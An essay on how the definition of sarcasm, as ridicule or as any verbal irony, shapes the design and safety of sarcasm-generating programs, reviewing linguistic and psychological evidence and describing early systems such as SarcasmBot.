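# Sarcasm-generating systems and hurtful ridicule: how the definition of sarcasm decides what counts as a safe generator

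## What a sarcasm generator does and why ridicule is a problem for it

A sarcasm generator is a program that writes sarcastic text, either as a reply to something a person has said or as a new version of a plain sentence. Researchers have built such programs since 2015 without agreeing on what counts as sarcasm. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023), a review of how researchers ask people to judge machine-written humour, irony and sarcasm, gives two examples that illustrate the disagreement. One is a remark to somebody who smells too strongly: "Nice perfume. How long did you marinate in it?" The other is from a traveller who has just heard about a train strike: "guess I'll have to use my wings and fly there myself."

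Loakman and colleagues list the perfume remark as sarcasm and the train remark, which mocks nobody, as non-sarcastic irony. They find a clearly aggressive intent in the perfume remark, where "marinate" likens the wearer to meat that has sat for hours in a glaze.

### The terms

Both remarks are verbal irony, in which the speaker says one thing while conveying a different, often opposite, meaning or attitude, and expects the hearer to recognise it. "Nice perfume" fits the "opposite" part well enough, since the speaker does not find the perfume nice. The remark about wings fits less neatly, because its opposite would be that the traveller cannot fly, which everybody already knew, whereas the remark conveys annoyance at the strike. The speaker's expectation that the hearer will see through the words separates irony from lying. Kader, Nujat and colleagues (2022) likewise say in *Computational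 Sarcasm Analysis on Social Media* that a sarcastic speaker does not intend to deceive.

To ridicule a person, a group, a thing or an idea is to present it as deserving to be laughed at. *Rhetorical strategies in Chinese and English talk show humor*, which compares the devices that comedians use, describes ridicule as making fun of someone or something and "casting contemptuous laughter" at them. The train remark may well be funny, but it does not invite contemptuous laughter at anyone.

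The target of a remark is the person, group, thing or situation that the remark evaluates. The perfume remark targets the wearer, and the train remark targets the strike. *Automatic Identification of Sarcasm Target* (Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2016) defines the term more narrowly, as "the entity or situation being ridiculed". In its examples, the target can be a thing, as when somebody praises a phone for its awesome battery that lasts 20 minutes, or a situation, as in "I love being ignored." It can also be a person the sentence does not name. When a teacher catches a student copying in a test and says, "Your parents must be so proud today!", the target is the student, although the sentence mentions the parents. A program that looked only for insulting words next to a name would miss this case.

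The wider sense of "target" is more useful for comparing the two remarks, because it leaves open whether a remark that evaluates something also ridicules it. A railway worker on strike might hear more scorn in the train remark than Loakman and colleagues do.

The addressee is the person to whom the speaker makes the remark. The wearer of the perfume is both addressee and target, and much of the psychological research concerns remarks of this kind. *Children's Comprehension of Irony*, a study of Polish-speaking preschoolers, contrasts "Nice job!", said to somebody who has spilled juice on the speaker's clothes, with "What great weather for a walk!", said as heavy rain begins. Only the first remark criticises the person who hears it. But the target and the addressee are often not the same. In another example from Joshi and colleagues, "You are as good at coding as he is at cooking", the speaker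 ridicules both the addressee and an absent man. *When Sugar-Coated Words Taste Dry*, on how people respond to irony, cites the observation that irony can bring speaker and hearer closer when they criticise a third party. If the speaker whispered the perfume remark to a friend about a colleague across the room, the friend might enjoy it.

A bystander is anyone else who reads or hears the remark. A chatbot's reply may have no bystanders while only one person can see it, but it may have thousands once that person posts it.

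Sarcasm has two competing definitions. The narrow one is verbal irony intended to ridicule or wound someone or something. The broad one is any verbal irony, whether or not it ridicules anyone. The perfume remark is sarcasm under both definitions, while the train remark is sarcasm only under the broad one.

Both definitions are common. Loakman and colleagues present the narrow one as the traditional view, and *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of programs that change the style of a text, cites a description of sarcasm as an utterance "designed to cut or give pain." Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Sarc7*, a test of how well language models recognise and write sarcasm, define it as remarks that convey the opposite of their literal meaning, with no mention of ridicule. *Sarcasm use in Turkish* notes that scholars have treated sarcasm as the same thing as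 verbal irony, as one type of it, and as something distinct from it. Many computer scientists don't choose between these views. Kader and colleagues found a number of papers in which researchers did not separate sarcasm from irony, reasoning that even human experts cannot easily tell them apart.

The narrow definition has stricter and looser versions. Țurcan and Filik (2016), in *An Eye-Tracking Investigation of Written Sarcasm Comprehension*, use the word only for irony that targets a person. In their examples, "You're early!" said to a colleague who arrives half an hour late is sarcasm, while "The weather is great today!" said in pouring rain is irony without sarcasm. The joke about the phone battery would not count as sarcasm under their definition, but it would under the one Loakman and colleagues give, which allows ridicule of "someone or something."

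### Replying and paraphrasing

*How to Describe Images in a More Funny Way?* (2022) divides programs that generate written sarcasm into those that write a sarcastic response to an input and those that write a sarcastic paraphrase of it. It then adds its own variant, in which the input is a picture.

*SarcasmBot* (Joshi, Kunchukuttan and colleagues, 2015) describes the earliest generator, a chatbot module that replies to everything sarcastically. To the question "Will he marry me?" it can reply, "He will marry only if badly drunk." The program supplied this opinion, which was not in the user's question.

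In the paraphrasing task, the program is given an opinion and has to express it sarcastically. Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *R^3*, start from sentences such as "I hate getting sick from fast food." Their simplest output is "I love getting sick from fast food", and a fuller version also calls stomach ache "just an additional side effect." A good paraphrase lets the reader recover the plain sentence. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* treats this as a form of style transfer, the task of changing how a text sounds while keeping its content, and notes that researchers have also worked in the opposite direction. For a task called sarcasm interpretation, Peled and Reichart collected about 3,000 tweets with the hashtag "#sarcasm" and had online workers write five non-sarcastic versions of each. Chakrabarty and colleagues later tested their system on plain sentences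 from that collection and a similar one.

The two tasks differ in who chooses the target. Chakrabarty and colleagues work from a list of characteristics of sarcasm, including that it evaluates something and has a target, and they say the input sentence supplies the evaluation and, to some degree, the target. A complaint about fast food becomes a sarcastic remark about fast food, and a complaint about a neighbour would presumably become one about the neighbour. They say in a footnote that they do not directly model negative intent, and that an output may be sarcastic and not merely ironic depending on the target in the input. So whoever typed the sentence bears much of the responsibility for whom the program mocks.

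A program that replies to users has to find its own target, and the obvious place to look is the user's message. SarcasmBot collects the nouns and names in the message to use as targets. In the marriage example, the user asks a hopeful question and is told that only a drunk man would say yes. She is both the addressee and the target, like the wearer of the perfume. The reply also targets "he", who is not there.

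A paraphraser can work as a replying program if it is given a reply to rewrite. Oprea, Wilson and Magdy (2022) used this method in *Should a Chatbot be Sarcastic?* to compare paraphrasers with replying programs. They took replies from DialoGPT, a dialogue program not designed to be sarcastic, and passed them through the system of Chakrabarty and colleagues.

### Why people build them

The most common motive for generating sarcasm is to make chatbots more like people. In the SarcasmBot paper, Joshi and colleagues appeal to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person conversing with it cannot tell whether it is a machine. They argue that because people are sarcastic, a machine must be able to express sarcasm to pass. They do not expect a module that is always sarcastic to be useful on its own, but they hope existing chatbots can incorporate it and become more "human". They leave the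 question of when a chatbot should be sarcastic to later work.

They also mention entertainment and a scientific reason. Writing rules that produce sarcasm requires a researcher to spell out how sarcasm works, and they thought this would help with detection, the much larger field in which programs try to recognise sarcasm written by people. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), a survey of research on sentiment in text, calls the ability to generate sarcastic sentences an important measure of language generation. Chakrabarty and colleagues add creative and humorous writing to the uses. They cite research in which sarcasm made both speakers and addressees more creative, and other work on its use to soften or sharpen criticism.

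Oprea and colleagues doubt that human-likeness is a good enough reason to generate sarcasm. They argue that people use sarcasm to achieve other goals rather than for its own sake. People use it to joke, to praise and to strengthen relationships, and a chatbot might reasonably do the same. They also use it to mock and to express contempt, which may be unwelcome from a machine. Even when the goal is good, a sarcastic sentence may affect a person differently when a machine produces it.

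This objection seems right, and it applies directly to the earliest system. The SarcasmBot paper describes sarcasm as having "an element of hostility," so a chatbot that became more human by learning sarcasm in that sense would also become somewhat hostile. The appeal to human-likeness is no help in deciding which parts of human sarcasm to leave out.

### Sarcasm from general language models

SarcasmBot and the system of Chakrabarty and colleagues were research programs built only to generate sarcasm. Today general language models, the kind behind ordinary AI assistants, write sarcasm on request. Gao and colleagues had one such model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produce 100 sarcastic statements with each of the prompting methods they compared. One of the seven types of sarcasm in their scheme is "obnoxious", which they define as rude or provocative sarcasm aimed at others and illustrate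 with "Nice driving! Did you get your license in a cereal box?" Like the perfume remark, this example follows a false compliment with an insulting question. The paper's general definition of sarcasm is the broad one.

A short instruction is enough to make a language model sarcastic. In one experiment, *Story Imprinting* (2026) uses a prompt that makes a model "consistently sarcastic", with "biting asides" and an "eye-rolling tone", while its answers stay accurate and helpful. ChatGPT users can get sarcasm without writing a prompt by choosing the "Cynical" personality in the settings menu. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes this personality as sarcastic, dry and often teasing, but not hostile. One of its sample replies correctly explains how ants farm fungi, then ends by saying that "most humans can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks."

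The builders of the early systems wrote their idea of sarcasm into rules that a reader can inspect. A general model told to "be sarcastic" relies instead on what it has learned about how people use the word, which has two meanings. Adding phrases such as "biting asides" or "not hostile" pushes the result toward one meaning or the other. The definition of sarcasm therefore matters to anyone who designs or uses an assistant with a sarcasm setting, as well as to the few researchers who build special-purpose generators.

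### The difficulty

People who work on sarcasm know that ridicule can hurt. *Humor Styles Predict Self-Reported Sarcasm Use in Interpersonal Communication* reports earlier findings that sarcastic speakers can seem meaner than literal ones and intent on mocking or hurting the person they're addressing. It also cites work that credits sarcasm with easing tension and strengthening relationships. *Chandler* (2021), which presents another system that generates replies, warns in its abstract that sarcastic communication can be offensive.

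Suppose a developer builds a generator to satisfy the narrow definition, under which sarcasm must ridicule someone. The perfume remark would count as a success. The train remark would count as a failure, however witty it is, because it mocks nobody. Making the generator more reliable would therefore make it ridicule people more consistently.

Now the developer adds a rule that the program must never ridicule anyone or anything. The rule excludes the perfume remark and everything else that counts as sarcasm under the narrow definition. The program can still write about strikes and wings, and its users may be happy with that, but it no longer generates sarcasm in the narrow sense.

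A milder rule would forbid ridicule of people and permit ridicule of things. Some versions of the narrow definition would still count the output as sarcasm, but Țurcan and Filik's would not, because it requires a person as the target. The rule would also be hard to apply. Gao and colleagues illustrate "polite" sarcasm with "Wow, what an interesting outfit you've chosen." The remark is literally about clothes, but the person who chose them would probably take it as ridicule of themselves.

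To resolve this conflict, Loakman and colleagues write that it would be "suboptimal" for a generator to ridicule people hurtfully, so one has to assume that researchers who build sarcasm generators use "sarcasm" to mean only verbal irony. The same part of their review gives the perfume remark as an example of sarcasm.

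## Is ridicule part of what sarcasm means?

Loakman and colleagues' second reason for treating sarcasm as plain verbal irony is linguistic. They say the word is changing, and that in popular use people increasingly perceive verbal irony as sarcasm. If they are right, a developer whose program jokes about train strikes is using the word in its ordinary sense when calling the jokes sarcasm. Otherwise, the developer is applying the word to jokes that lack the ridicule it still implies.

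### The evidence for the narrow definition

The word "sarcasm" comes from the Greek verb *sarkazein*, which meant to tear flesh, bite the lip in rage or sneer. The earliest English example in the Oxford English Dictionary, from a 1579 note on Edmund Spenser's *The Shepheardes Calender*, concerns an ironical remark "spoken in derision" of some rude wits. The adjective "sarcastic" appeared about a century later, and the dictionary defines it with words such as "cutting" and "caustic".

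Etymology is weak evidence about what a word means now. Dictionaries are better evidence because they record how people write, but they don't quite support the narrow definition either. That definition requires both ridicule and irony, whereas some authorities treat sarcasm as ridicule without irony. Eric Partridge, in his guide *Usage and Abusage*, held that sarcasm "means precisely what it says", only sharply, and he warned readers not to confuse it with irony. In a stock example, often attributed to Winston Churchill, the speaker literally means his retort that tomorrow he will be sober but the other person will still be ugly.

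It is also unclear how much authority a dictionary has over the meaning of "sarcasm". In *Verbal Irony Processing*, Skalicky raises this question about the word "ironic", using Alanis Morissette's song of that name, which comedians and other critics have mocked for misusing the word. He asks whether the critics are right or the dictionary's definition is deficient, and whether the dictionary has the authority to settle the matter.

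In *The Differential Role of Ridicule in Sarcasm and Irony*, Lee and Katz (1998) tested the proposal that sarcasm and irony both work by reminding the hearer of something, but that only sarcasm ridicules a specific victim. Undergraduates read passages and judged one remark in each. One group rated how good an example of sarcasm the remark was, and another rated how good an example of irony it was. Because nobody rated both, the task did not prompt anyone to invent a contrast between the two words.

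In the first experiment, Lee and Katz varied whether the remark involved ridicule, which changed the ratings for sarcasm but not for irony. In the second, they found that how much each remark ridiculed a specific victim correlated more strongly with the sarcasm ratings than with the irony ratings.

This is the best evidence for the narrow definition, because it concerns how people understand the word. But the students rated how *good* an example each remark was, not whether it was an example at all. People would probably rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, but a penguin is still a bird. The results show that ridicule makes a remark more typically sarcastic, but not whether a remark without ridicule can be sarcastic too. Lee and Katz themselves conclude only that having a particular person to ridicule is one of the differences between sarcasm and irony.

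In *What is the difference between irony and sarcasm?*, Filik, Țurcan and colleagues (2019) looked for that difference in brain activity. They wrote 60 short stories, each in three versions that ended with the same remark. In one story, Bernice and Caitlin print out their university applications, and Bernice says, "Very formal!" In the sarcastic version, Caitlin chooses pink paper. In the version with non-sarcastic irony, the printer has only pink paper. In the literal version, Caitlin uses letter-headed paper. Seventeen people each read 20 stories in each version in a brain scanner, plus 20 others that ended in sincere criticism. After each story, they said whether the final comment was ironic. They answered correctly about 95 or 96 percent of the time for all three versions.

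Non-sarcastic irony produced more activity than the literal remarks in areas that researchers associate with reasoning about other people's minds and with resolving conflicts of meaning. Sarcastic irony involved more regions, including some linked to the appreciation of humour. Compared directly with non-sarcastic irony, sarcasm produced more activity in the supplementary motor area, the putamen and the cerebellum. Filik and colleagues had thought sarcasm might also produce more activity in the amygdala, which responds to emotion, but they did not find this. Their statistical threshold did not correct for the large number of brain locations tested, and they had only 17 readers, so the exact regions are somewhat uncertain.

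Even if the results for every brain region held up, the experiment could not show what "sarcasm" means. Filik and colleagues decided beforehand that only the remark about Caitlin's choice was sarcastic, and nobody in the scanner answered a question about sarcasm. The scans do suggest that people process criticism of a person differently from a comment on a situation, and other evidence supports this. Filik and colleagues cite a study in which children of five and six understood that ironic speakers meant the opposite of what they said, but only children of nine and ten rated sarcastic criticism as "meaner" than other ironic criticism. But a difference in how people respond to the two kinds of remark does not settle whether the English word "sarcasm" covers one or both.

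Filik and colleagues define sarcasm as irony directed at a person with the intent to *criticise*, but Loakman and colleagues mistakenly credit them with the statement that sarcasm is intended to ridicule someone or something. Filik and colleagues' paper lists ridicule among the purposes that other researchers have suggested for irony and sarcasm, along with humour, aggression and seeming in control of one's emotions. A teacher who says "That was clever" to a pupil who has mixed the wrong chemicals is criticising the pupil, but may not want to make the class laugh.

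Other recent definitions in psychology also leave room for sarcasm without ridicule. *An Experimental Study on Sarcasm Comprehension in School Children* treats sarcasm as directed at a specific person and more aggressive than other irony, but lists its goals as mocking or teasing, reprimanding, and being funny. Its example is "Congratulations, perfect cooking!", said over a burned chicken. In *Understanding Sarcasm's Neural Correlates Through a Novel fMRI Spanish Paradigm*, Vassolo, Ocampo and colleagues (2025) write that sarcasm is "often" intended to criticise, mock or be humorous, which makes ridicule common in sarcasm but not required.

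### How people use the word

Loakman and colleagues support their claim that the word's meaning is shifting with two studies, Gibbs (1986) and Bryant and Fox Tree (2002), but neither is a study of vocabulary. In *On the Psycholinguistics of Sarcasm*, Gibbs reports six experiments, three on how fast people read sarcastic remarks and three on how well they remembered them. His example, "You're a fine friend" (meaning "You're a bad friend"), criticises the person who hears it, so it would also count as sarcasm under the narrow definition. Bryant and Fox Tree tested how people recognise irony in remarks from radio talk shows. When people heard the remarks, or read them in a suitable context, they rated the originally ironic ones as more sarcastic than the others. This shows that people are willing to call irony sarcastic when asked to rate how sarcastic it is. It doesn't show that they would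 choose the word themselves, or that earlier generations would have used it differently.

More direct evidence comes from people who use the word unprompted. For *Mock Politeness in English and Italian*, Taylor (2015) collected about 96 million words from two online forums, one British and one Italian, and studied how users labelled mock politeness, which is polite on the surface but makes an impolite point. She found that mock politeness cannot be equated with sarcasm, and that the label a remark received depended partly on the role of the person judging it and the gender of the person who made it. So two people who agree on what somebody said and meant may still disagree about whether to call it sarcastic.

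Taylor (2016), in *The relationship between irony and sarcasm*, compares everyday talk about irony and sarcasm in Britain and Italy with the academic concepts. She quotes the linguist Salvatore Attardo, who wrote in 2000 that there was "no consensus" on whether the two are essentially the same thing. People also differ over what counts as irony. Loakman and colleagues cite Frenda and colleagues' 2023 collection of ironic texts, in which perceptions of irony varied with generation and nationality, even among speakers of the same language.

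The iSarcasm dataset, which Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy published in 2020, provides another kind of evidence. They asked Twitter users to supply their own sarcastic tweets, so the label "sarcastic" came from the person who wrote the tweet. The dataset then divides these tweets into categories adapted from a 2000 paper by Leggitt and Gibbs on emotional reactions to irony:

- *Sarcasm* contradicts the state of affairs and is critical of an addressee.
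- *Irony* contradicts the state of affairs but is not obviously critical of an addressee.
- *Satire* appears to support an addressee but contains disagreement and mockery.
- *Understatement* plays down the importance of the state of affairs.
- *Overstatement* describes it in obviously exaggerated terms.
- A *rhetorical question* invites an inference that plainly contradicts it.

"Sarcasm" is therefore both the writers' name for the whole collection and the name of one category in it. The perfume remark would go under sarcasm and the train remark under irony, although their writers might well have called both sarcastic. People submitted tweets of the ironic kind when asked for their sarcasm, which is fairly good evidence for the broad definition because it shows how they use the word about their own remarks.

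The sarcasm category is also narrower than it looks, because it requires criticism of an *addressee*. If somebody whispers the perfume remark to a friend, it ridicules the colleague across the room but does not criticise the friend. On a strict reading, the remark would no longer count as sarcasm, though it would be no kinder. Satire also involves mockery, so a researcher could not find all the ridicule in the dataset by selecting only the tweets in the sarcasm category.

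Some scholars deliberately use "sarcasm" in the broad sense. Giora (1998) says that the topic of *Irony*, a handbook chapter, is "sarcasm", which the chapter will call "verbal irony". The philosopher Elisabeth Camp makes no real distinction between the two, according to *Unit 8 Pragmatics and Sarcasm* (2021), a set of lecture slides on her paper *Sarcasm, Pretense, and the Semantics/Pragmatics Distinction* (2012). In the paper, Camp sorts sarcasm by what the speaker reverses. This can be a whole statement, a single word within a statement, a statement mockingly introduced with "like" ("Like that's a good idea"), or the act the speaker seems to perform, as when somebody says thank you for a favour that nobody did. None of these four kinds is defined by having a victim.

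In *Sarcasm in Conversational Action*, Camp calls sarcasm a tool for "joking, nudging and shaming one another into conversational alignment". Her examples, which include "You sure know a lot" and "How old did you say you were?", are not especially gentle. But on this view shaming is one use of sarcasm among several, and a speaker who is only joking is just as sarcastic.

Friendly uses of sarcasm support the same conclusion. DeHart, Gold and colleagues (2012), in *Sarcasm as Verbal Rough-and-Tumble Play in Adolescents' Interactions with Siblings and Friends*, compare teenagers' sarcasm to play-fighting, particularly among boys. The language looks aggressive but can serve social purposes other than harm. The study was exploratory, and the comparison also lends some support to the opposing view, since play-fighting involves pretend blows and sometimes a real one. A defender of the narrow definition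 could reply that banter contains ridicule which neither side takes seriously. But that reply requires treating "intended to ridicule" and "intended to wound" as different things, and a definition that joins them with "or" will count affectionate banter and deliberate cruelty as equally good sarcasm.

On balance, the evidence suggests that ridicule is typical of sarcasm but, for many speakers, no longer necessary. The evidence that the word's meaning has shifted recently is weaker than Loakman and colleagues suggest. Lee and Katz's finding still matters to anyone who asks people to judge a generator's output, because people who accept a remark without a victim as sarcastic may nevertheless prefer one with a victim.

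### Do theories of irony need a victim?

In *Chandler*, Oprea, Wilson and Magdy review the main accounts of irony from linguistics, philosophy and psychology. They present them as theories of sarcasm, although most were meant to explain verbal irony in general. So a theory that doesn't require a victim can't prove that the word "sarcasm" covers victimless remarks, but it can show whether ridicule is part of how irony works or something a speaker adds to it.

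The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation normally cooperate and follow certain maxims, one of which is not to say what they believe to be false. Suppose somebody says "What lovely weather" in a storm. The hearer sees that this is plainly false and that the speaker is not trying to hide it. Assuming that the speaker is still cooperating, the hearer looks for something the speaker could sensibly mean and arrives at the opposite, that the weather is terrible. These steps don't involve a victim or even contempt.

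Popa-Wyatt (2014) argues that expressing attitudes such as mocking, scorning and teasing is essential to irony, and that traditional Gricean accounts leave this out. Oprea, Wilson and Magdy make two further objections in *Chandler*. A speaker can be sarcastic without saying anything false, as when "This was not the best movie ever" means that the film was bad. Speakers also say plainly false things when they use metaphors, which need not be sarcastic.

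Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed in 1981 that an ironic speaker echoes a thought to show what she thinks of it. *Chandler* gives an example in which Alice asks Bob to bring an umbrella on a walk, and he refuses, saying it will not rain. It rains as soon as they leave the house, and Alice says, "It's definitely not raining." On the opposite-meaning account, she is telling Bob that it is raining. That is unlikely to be her message, because Bob can see the rain and has to know what Alice believes about it before he can recognise her sarcasm. On the echo account, she echoes Bob's earlier claim and distances herself from it.

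Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) point out in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony* that an echo needs something earlier to echo, whereas an opposite meaning does not. They tested the two accounts with a reading task, and the results favoured the echo account. Gibbs's experiments also fit it, since his readers understood sarcasm faster and remembered it more often when it explicitly echoed an earlier opinion, a belief or a social norm. But the account does not cover a remark like "Thanks for leaving the umbrella at home", which Alice could have said instead and which echoes nothing that Bob said. Oprea, Wilson and Magdy add that people also echo one another without sarcasm, and that the theory does not distinguish these echoes from sarcastic ones.

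The echo account does require a negative attitude toward a thought. Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, describes irony as expressing a "derogatory, dissociative attitude" and says that the speaker communicates her stance on whether a proposition deserves belief. Contempt for the thought becomes contempt for a person only if somebody present held it and should have known better, as Bob did. If Alice and Bob had agreed to leave the umbrella behind, Alice would be using the same words to make fun of their shared optimism. If she were echoing only the general hope that June will be dry, she would have nobody in particular to despise.

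**Pretence.** Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in 1984 that the ironic speaker is acting. When Alice says that it isn't raining, she plays a foolish person addressing an audience gullible enough to believe it, and she expects Bob to see through the act. Her negative attitude is towards the fool, the gullible audience and the situation she is acting out. The fool and the audience can be laughed at, but they are imaginary. The ridicule has a real victim only if the fool resembles someone, as the fool here resembles Bob. In a later version by Clark, speaker and hearer pretend together, which makes the hearer more of a partner than a target. Oprea, Wilson and Magdy object that pretence does not distinguish sarcasm from parody.

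*How to Be Sarcastic* (Kreuz and Glucksberg, 1989) tries to explain why "What lovely weather" works as sarcasm in any storm, whereas "What awful weather" is puzzling on a sunny day. It proposes that listeners recognise sarcasm when a remark alludes to some earlier state of affairs. Social norms and expectations are almost always positive, so a positive remark can allude to them without help. A negative remark needs something more explicit to allude to, and a victim can provide it. If a friend had insisted that rain would ruin the picnic, saying "What awful weather" in the sunshine would remind everyone of that forecast and make the friend the victim.

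Three experiments, using stories with and without a victim, supported the theory. So a victim helps people understand one kind of sarcastic remark, but the more common kind works without one. Yet the same researchers made the claim about ridicule that Lee and Katz set out to test. The two positions are compatible if the reminder makes a remark ironic and the victim makes it sarcastic. Ridicule would then be part of what "sarcasm" means, but not part of the mechanism that makes a remark ironic.

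**Implicit display.** Akira Utsumi's theory, from 1996, is the most exact of the five, and Oprea, Wilson and Magdy chose it as the basis of their generator. It begins with what Utsumi calls an ironic environment, which exists when:

1. the speaker has an expectation;
2. the expectation later fails;
3. the speaker has a negative attitude toward the failure.

A remark made in such an environment is sarcastic if it displays all three parts indirectly. To do so, it must allude to the failed expectation, imply the negative attitude without stating it, and include pragmatic insincerity, which means deliberately and visibly breaking a norm of sincere conversation, for example by saying something plainly false.

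The train remark meets Utsumi's conditions for sarcasm. The traveller expected a train, the strike stopped it, and the traveller is annoyed. Offering to fly there with wings alludes to the journey, is obviously insincere and shows the annoyance. The perfume remark also meets the conditions, if the speaker expected people to wear less perfume. "Nice perfume" is insincere, and the question about marinating makes the displeasure clear. The theory therefore puts the two remarks in the same class. Loakman and colleagues separate them because one has a victim, but none of Utsumi's conditions involves a victim.

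The required attitude is also milder than contempt. It is a negative attitude towards the failure of the expectation, and *Chandler* notes that it can vary in strength and can be serious or joking. Whether it is directed at a person depends mostly on what the speaker expected. A traveller who expected a train may be cross with nobody in particular, but somebody who says "You're early!" to a colleague half an hour late expected the colleague to be on time, and that disappointment can easily turn into disappointment with the colleague.

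As *Chandler* presents Utsumi's theory, a remark is sarcastic if and only if it displays all three components, but its degree of sarcasm is proportional to how many of them it displays. A remark that displays two would seem to be both somewhat sarcastic and not sarcastic at all. The idea of degrees fits the ratings that Lee and Katz collected better than the strict rule does. But ridicule does not raise the degree of sarcasm in Utsumi's theory, although in Lee and Katz's first experiment it affected how good an example of sarcasm a remark seemed.

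### Hard cases

Two further definitions show how widely uses of the word vary. *The Adjustment of Complexity on Sarcasm Processing in Chinese* equates sarcasm with critical irony, which expresses a negative meaning in positive words, whether or not it concerns a person. In *Irony and Sarcasm in Ethical Perspective*, Airaksinen (2020) defines irony as calling something bad good, and sarcasm as calling something good bad. His example of sarcasm comes from Euripides' *Bacchae*, where the god Dionysus tells King Pentheus that the name Pentheus suits him because it suggests misfortune. Airaksinen denies that sarcasm is biting irony, and he does not claim that his definitions fit every case.

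The table applies five definitions to five remarks. "Yes" means that the remark counts as sarcasm.

| Remark | Irony that ridicules a specific victim | Irony about a person | Negative meaning in positive words | Calling something good bad | Any verbal irony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nice perfume. How long did you marinate in it?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Brilliant work, me," from a driver who has locked her keys in the car | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
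| "The weather is great today!" in pouring rain | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You're hopeless at this," to a friend who has just won at chess | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "You're an idiot." | No | No | No | No | No |

The driver's remark satisfies the narrow definition because it has a victim who looks foolish, but the victim is the speaker, who has chosen to be one. So even a strict reading of the narrow definition does not require a speaker to mock other people. If the driver says it to a passenger, the remark would not fall into iSarcasm's sarcasm category, since it does not criticise the addressee.

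The remark about the weather is the clearest counterexample to the claim that sarcasm requires ridicule, at least for people who would call the remark sarcastic. Țurcan and Filik would not, because its target is not a person. It seems strained to reply that the speaker is ridiculing the weather, since the speaker is complaining about the rain, and rain cannot look foolish. But a remark about the weather can still be hurtful. Alice's "It's definitely not raining" is also about the weather, and Bob has good reason to take it personally.

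The remark to the chess player is ironic praise, a negative statement that conveys a positive judgement. It might echo the friend's own prediction, before the game, that she would lose badly. Anyone who calls the remark sarcastic must accept that sarcasm does not require ridicule, because the speaker presents the friend as skilled. Psychologists are inconsistent about whether ironic praise counts as sarcasm. *The Adjustment of Complexity on Sarcasm Processing in Chinese* divides irony into complimentary and critical kinds and calls only the critical kind "sarcasm". But Filik and colleagues, who define sarcasm by its intent to criticise, also mention "positive sarcastic ironies" that express a compliment. Utsumi's theory can accommodate the remark if the negative attitude is a joking one, such as pretended disappointment that the predicted defeat never came.

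"You're an idiot" tests the opposite claim, that ridicule is *sufficient* for sarcasm. Loakman and colleagues call it a blatant insult and list it as an example of non-sarcasm. It may well ridicule the hearer, but it isn't ironic, because the speaker means it literally. All five definitions exclude it. Partridge might have been less sure that it isn't sarcasm, since he thought sarcasm was direct.

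Another of their examples of sarcasm is harder to classify. The speaker professes astonishment that "someone so average and unremarkable" has any self-esteem. The speaker does seem to think the person is average and unremarkable, so only the astonishment, which presents an insult as admiration, might be insincere. If that is enough to make the sentence ironic, a writer can turn almost any insult into sarcasm by adding a little false wonder. If it isn't, Loakman and colleagues' own example qualifies as sarcasm mainly because it ridicules someone.

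In the last case, the speaker intends one thing and the hearer understands another. Suppose someone tells a friend who has just cooked an excellent dinner, "Well, you've clearly never cooked before." He means it as a compliment, but she has worried about the meal all day and hears mockery. Under a definition based on intention, the remark is not sarcasm in the narrow sense, because he did not mean to ridicule her. She may still call it sarcastic, and Taylor's finding that the label depends on the judge's role suggests that such disagreements are likely. Knowing the definition would not make her feel better. If a program had written the remark, it would also be unclear whose intention should count, since the developer and the user may both have had no intention toward her.

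## How builders define sarcasm and what their systems write

Loakman and colleagues assume that people who build sarcasm generators mean only verbal irony. In their own review, however, they wanted to report on irony and sarcasm separately but could not always be certain which definition a paper used, so they sorted the papers by title instead.

Most builders define sarcasm, usually in harsh terms. Five of the six systems described below come with a definition that mentions hostility, contempt, ridicule, hurt feelings or language directed against an individual. Only Chandler's does not. The assumption is therefore mostly wrong about what builders write in their papers.

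It could still be right about what they built, because a definition affects a program only if some step carries it out. The six systems date from 2015 to 2023 and are mainly of historical interest, now that researchers such as Gao and colleagues can get sarcasm from a general language model by describing a type and an emotion in the prompt. But a reader can follow the older systems step by step and check whether any step represents ridicule or a victim.

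### Insults written in advance

Joshi and colleagues define sarcasm as text whose literal sentiment differs from its implied sentiment and which involves some hostility. SarcasmBot produces it from templates. An analyser records the type of question the user asked, the tense, the pronouns, the sentiment and any offensive words. It also lists the names and nouns that will serve as targets. A selector then chooses one of eight generators, which fills in a template.

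| Generator | When the selector uses it | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive word | The user swears | "You are really very classy!" |
| Sentiment | The user makes a positive or negative statement | "Poor you!" (to somebody excited about a new job) |
| Verb and situation | Yes-or-no questions with several names or nouns, and some opinion questions | "Hmm..I used to meet James if I felt stupid." |
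| Unreal situation | Yes-or-no questions with words like "will" | "He will marry only if badly drunk" |
| Hyperbole | Other yes-or-no questions, and some opinion questions | "That was the best video game in the history of humankind!" |
| Person and attribute | Some opinion questions | "I think that Jim is Tom Cruise minus talent" |
| Unrelated reason | "Why" questions that contain a name or noun | "Because Jim loves to play the piano" (on why Jim missed a date) |
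| Random | No other rule applies | "How exciting! Yawn!" |

The reply about Tom Cruise insults Jim, but the program has no information about him and could produce the same sentence about anybody. When a user asks for an opinion, the selector picks one of three generators at random. The one for people and attributes takes a name from the question, an actor from one list and a trait from another, and joins them with "plus" or "minus". The result is barely ironic. The comparison with a film star sounds like a compliment until the last two words, but the insult itself is literal.

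Other generators can also produce mockery of people. The one for verbs and situations compares liking a man called Tim to liking "being stuck in the elevator all night". Joshi and colleagues picked such situations by hand from tweets tagged "#sarcasm", so this generator reuses scorn that people had already expressed.

*Chandler* describes a later test in which Oprea, Wilson and Magdy gave SarcasmBot 250 tweets about things people had done. It produced only 28 different replies. Twelve join a positive exclamation to a negative one, like "How exciting! Yawn!" Another, "You are such a simple person!", insults the user with no obvious irony. Six comment on an offensive word, including "Unbelievable that you just said 'sobbing'! You are really very classy!" Presumably the program's word list counted "sobbing" as offensive. Joshi and colleagues included the generator for offensive words because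 people often answer rude language with sarcasm, but this reply mocks a user for mentioning tears.

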